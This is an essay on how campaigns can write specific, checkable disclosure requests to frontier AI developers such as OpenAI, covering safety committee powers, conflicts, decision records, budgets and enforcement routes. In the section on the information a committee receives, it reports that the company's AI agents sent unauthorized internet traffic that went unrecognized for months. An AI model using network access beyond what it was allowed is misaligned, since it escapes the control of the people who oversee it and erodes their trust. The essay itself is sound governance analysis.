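The August 2025 letter asked OpenAI whether its nonprofit's directors had potential financial conflicts. OpenAI could have replied that all its directors follow a conflicts policy, which is true of almost any board. A request for the value of each director's shareholdings, reported in bands, would protect some privacy while still distinguishing a token holding from a very large one.

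A company may call members independent under a definition it wrote itself. NASA has a stricter test for the teams that check software whose failure could endanger astronauts. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, those teams must be technically, managerially and financially independent, because one kind of independence alone isn't enough. A director who owns no shares would fail that test if they depended on the chief executive for reappointment and a large yearly fee.

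### The information a body receives

> For each frontier model released since January 1, 2026, state when the body received the safety test results and any outside evaluators' reports, whether it received them in full, and how many working days it then had before the decision. For each serious incident, state when staff first noticed it and when the body first heard about it.

The request covers incidents because warnings can take months to reach anyone who understands them. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized internet traffic from its agents in May 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, but the company recognized the traffic's wider significance only after an audit in July. Outsiders don't know when the Safety and Security Committee heard about it.

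An outside evaluator can confirm when it delivered its report, and the launch date is public. But a company could send a committee 2,000 pages that leave out the awkward subjects. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists questions that the people overseeing risk should be able to answer, including whether the company's models are far more capable than the public knows and whether a few employees could end up controlling powerful systems with little oversight. A campaign could ask which of these questions the committee received written answers to in the past year.

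Under METR's draft, independent experts would answer such questions at least quarterly, and employees could comment anonymously on the experts' report, which should catch some omissions. METR doesn't present the draft as its ideal framework, but it placed the text in the public domain, so a campaign can copy its wording.

### A dated record of decisions

> Within 90 days of each decision to release, delay or cancel a frontier model, publish the date, who decided, and the safety committee's first written recommendation. State whether the decision changed after that recommendation and whether anyone overruled it. Publish yearly totals, even if they are zero.

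Anyone can check the record against the company's launches to see whether a released model is missing, but outsiders may never hear about a cancelled one. An independent reviewer with access to the company's internal list of models should therefore confirm that the record is complete.

The request covers the *first* recommendation because a committee's members could drop their objections before the formal vote, leaving a record of unanimous approvals. It still can't capture an objection made only over the phone.

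Campaigns shouldn't use the number of blocked launches as a score. A zero might mean that the models were safe or that the committee was weak, and a committee could raise its score by blocking trivial things. Rosenbacke and colleagues also reject the count of stops as a score, and think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more revealing.

One proposal is for a much fuller record that includes earlier choices, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. An independent supervisor would read all of it, and the public would get a summary. People who raised objections would stay anonymous to the public, but anyone who overrode a warning would be named. A record of release decisions is a better place to start, because outsiders can check at least some of its entries.

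### Staff and budget

> Each year, state how many full-time staff work for the body itself, how much it spent, whether it can hire advisers without management's approval, and how often management refused its requests for staff or money. Give the previous year's figures using the same definitions.

According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff in November 2025. Asking how many staff work for "the body itself" keeps a company from counting every engineer with "safety" in their job title.

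This is the hardest of the six answers to confirm, since a company's accounts rarely show what one committee spends. A campaign would need an auditor or a signed statement from the committee's chair. Some developers may have little spending to count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of twelve companies 0% for involving internal auditors, although it scored their documents rather than their practice.

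### From a vague demand to a finished one

If a campaign asks OpenAI to "be transparent about safety governance", OpenAI could reply with a blog post or a link to its framework, and the campaign couldn't show that the company had refused.

The campaign has to decide what it most wants to know, which might be whether the Safety and Security Committee can stop a launch by itself. If it asks OpenAI to "publish the committee's powers", OpenAI could describe them again, and the existing descriptions already differ. The campaign should request the document that sets out those powers. It shouldn't call this the committee's "charter", because OpenAI uses that word for its mission statement. It should address the request to both the company and the Foundation, so that neither can reply that the document belongs to the other.

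The campaign should publish its test for a good answer along with the request. Medical researchers state before a trial what will count as success, so that they can't adjust the standard to fit the result. Publishing the test likewise keeps the campaign from rejecting a good answer because it wanted a conflict with the developer.

The finished request might read:

> By March 31, 2027, OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation should publish the full text of the resolution or other document that sets out the Safety and Security Committee's powers, membership and procedures, with all amendments. They should post it on the web page that carries the Frontier Governance Framework, mark and explain any redactions, and keep earlier versions online. On the same page, they should list every frontier model they have decided to release, delay or cancel since January 1, 2026, with the date the committee considered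 it and what the committee decided. OpenAI meets this request if, on April 1, 2027, a reader without an account can open the document, and the list includes GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. A summary of the document isn't enough. If no such document exists, they can publish a signed statement saying so in its place.

OpenAI might publish the document but refuse to publish the list, since the committee's chair has already declined to tell a reporter whether the committee ever halted a release. Because the request has two parts, everyone could see which one OpenAI had refused. If the document is vague about whether the committee can block a launch, the campaign would know that the committee's power is unsettled even in writing, and could ask the board to settle it.

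### Developers' objections

Trade secrets are a poor reason to withhold the rules for removing a committee member, but a better reason to withhold the record of a model that nobody outside the company knows about. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) accept in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that some details could alert competitors to a new training run long before the model's release. They suggest giving such details to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay. The 90 days in the model wording allow for this delay. A company that needs longer can publish an entry that gives only the date, its reason for withholding the rest, and when it will publish the rest.

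Developers can also object that disclosure weakens security. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that publishing who holds which power also shows where to apply pressure. If a developer names the two people who can stop a launch, someone who wants it to go ahead knows whom to threaten or bribe. That is a reason to leave out junior employees' names and the technical evidence behind a decision, but a weak reason to hide directors' names, many of which are already public.

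Fear of publicity could make deliberation less candid. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to disclose may discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, in case it has to publish what it finds. This risk is a serious objection to publishing minutes. It also applies somewhat to publishing the record of decisions, because members might settle disagreements privately to keep them out of the record. It barely applies to publishing a committee's powers, since those don't reveal what anyone said.

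Rivals would mostly learn about a company's committees from its disclosures, which won't help them train a better model, though the company may complain that they will benefit while disclosing nothing themselves. Disclosure does put the company's reputation at risk, because a company that admits to an override will look worse than one that keeps quiet. A campaign can reduce this risk by asking several companies for the same facts on the same date.

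Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosure could also let a company with weak governance defend itself by pointing to one with weaker governance. A campaign should therefore publish its own standard as well as a ranking.

Company lawyers will probably object most strongly on grounds of litigation risk, since SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their frameworks and for making misleading statements. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies would therefore be safest saying nothing about catastrophic risk. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith partly answers this objection.

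A campaign can ask for most facts as dated statements outside the framework, and request binding promises only for the few rules that matter most. Nothing a company does later can breach a statement about the past, such as "The committee considered the model on August 20", but the company might break a promise such as "The committee will consider every model".

### Checking what the public can't see

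When a company has a good reason to withhold something, an outsider can sometimes check it privately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses technical ways around the underlying problem, known in the arms control literature as the transparency-security trade-off. One is a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. In principle, a company could prove that its record contained an entry for every model on a confidential list. But no proof can reveal an objection that nobody wrote down or a model that someone left off the list.

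For most governance questions, a person with access to the files would be enough. METR's draft framework would give outside reviewers the unredacted version of a report on internal use and the company's planned redactions. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it asked METR to comment on whether its redactions to a risk report were appropriate. A reviewer of a safety committee could read the full record and publish one page stating whether the company's totals were right and whether it had withheld anything important.

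A campaign should ask who pays the reviewer, who can dismiss them, and whether the company can veto publication. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors are paid by the state or from a levy, so a bank can't stop their pay because it dislikes their findings. They propose that AI companies contribute to a shared fund for the same reason.

### Choosing a route

A campaign can ask the company directly for information, ask it to put a promise in its statutory framework, try to change the law, or work through investors and attorneys general. The best route depends on what information the campaign wants.

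| Information | Where to start | Why | Where to go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | The company's statutory framework | A promise there is enforceable and short enough to write in a sentence | New York's new office, for a rule |
| Overruling | The company's statutory framework | A promise about powers means little if someone can quietly override it | New York's new office, for a rule |
| Members and conflicts | Investors, or the attorneys general for OpenAI | They already have reasons to examine conflicts | The company |
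| Information received | The company | It can answer for past launches without promising anything | Illinois's auditors, from 2028 |
| Decisions and overrides | The company, for past decisions | No law requires it to publish them | Legislators |
| Staff and budget | The company | The figures are cheap to collect | Investors, who can compare them each year |

**Asking the company** is quickest, and a campaign can ask for anything. SB 53 encourages developers to make disclosures in their transparency reports that are "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", in the text reproduced by AGORA. But the company can refuse, or agree and later stop. Companies scored an average of 53% on the White House commitments, which is a reason to set a date for checking whether the company has kept its word.

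**A promise in the statutory framework** is harder to get and worth more, because SB 53 makes it enforceable. The wording has to leave the company something it could fail to do. "The safety committee oversees releases" is too weak. A stronger version would be:

> We will not release a frontier model until the safety committee has approved the release in a recorded vote. If the board overrules the committee, we will publish that fact within 30 days.

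This route suits rules about launches, which belong under the framework's fourth and ninth topics, but it works less well for a trust's power to elect directors because the ninth topic generally doesn't cover that power.

**Amending the law** would bind every large developer, including those that ignore campaigns. Adding this clause to the ninth topic in SB 53 might be enough: "including the powers, membership, appointment and removal of each body that reviews a decision to deploy a frontier model, and each instance in which anyone overruled it". Passing the amendment would be politically difficult. According to California Assembly staff, legislators narrowed SB 53 before it passed, for example by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. Congress could also override whatever a state adds.

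Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law that lets agencies set standards and enforce them. New York's office already has some power to make rules, so a campaign could ask it for rules without waiting for Congress.

**Investors** have the most influence before a company sells its shares, when it needs their money. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition has asked the SEC to ensure that OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. The two argue that the SEC should pause OpenAI's offering or attach conditions to it until the company does so. Large funds could also publish which AI companies in their portfolios have answered a set of governance questions. After a listing, investors' votes may count for little, as at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority.

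**Attorneys general** are most useful to campaigns about OpenAI, because a charity controls the company. The California Attorney General obtained written conditions from OpenAI in 2025 and published them. But an attorney general can also keep the information it collects confidential, so a campaign should ask the office to make OpenAI *publish* a yearly account of the committee's decisions, not just to investigate them.

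### Whether disclosing a power makes it real

Critics of disclosure can argue that publishing the rules of a committee that can only advise does not give the committee any more power. The published rules might even help the company by making the committee look more serious than it is.

OpenAI's history partly supports this objection. Its nonprofit formally controlled the business for years, but Public Citizen, a critic of the company, told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the nonprofit was "little more than a rubber stamp". The nonprofit's board did dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. That is a good reason to doubt that a formal power will be effective when employees and investors oppose its use.

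A regulator can also fail to use powers it clearly has. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the Swiss financial regulator FINMA raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Disclosure doesn't create powers, so a campaign that wants a committee to have a veto should ask for one. But outsiders often don't know whether the committee already has a veto. If the published rules show that it can only advise, the company can no longer imply otherwise, and the campaign can ask for a specific change. If the rules do give it a veto, publishing them may make the veto easier to use, because committee members can quote them to a chief executive who wants to launch anyway.

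The effect of a request will depend on what happens to a company that gives a bad answer. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumors spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Publication mattered because a bank could lose its membership. AI developers have no comparable association that could expel them. Customers, investors or regulators would have to penalize them instead, and so far they have rarely done so over a company's governance.

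A campaign can prepare for this by deciding, before it sends the request, how it will respond to each possible answer. If OpenAI publishes rules under which the committee can only request a delay, for example, the campaign could immediately ask the board for a binding veto and ask the attorneys general whether the rules match the conditions they agreed to.
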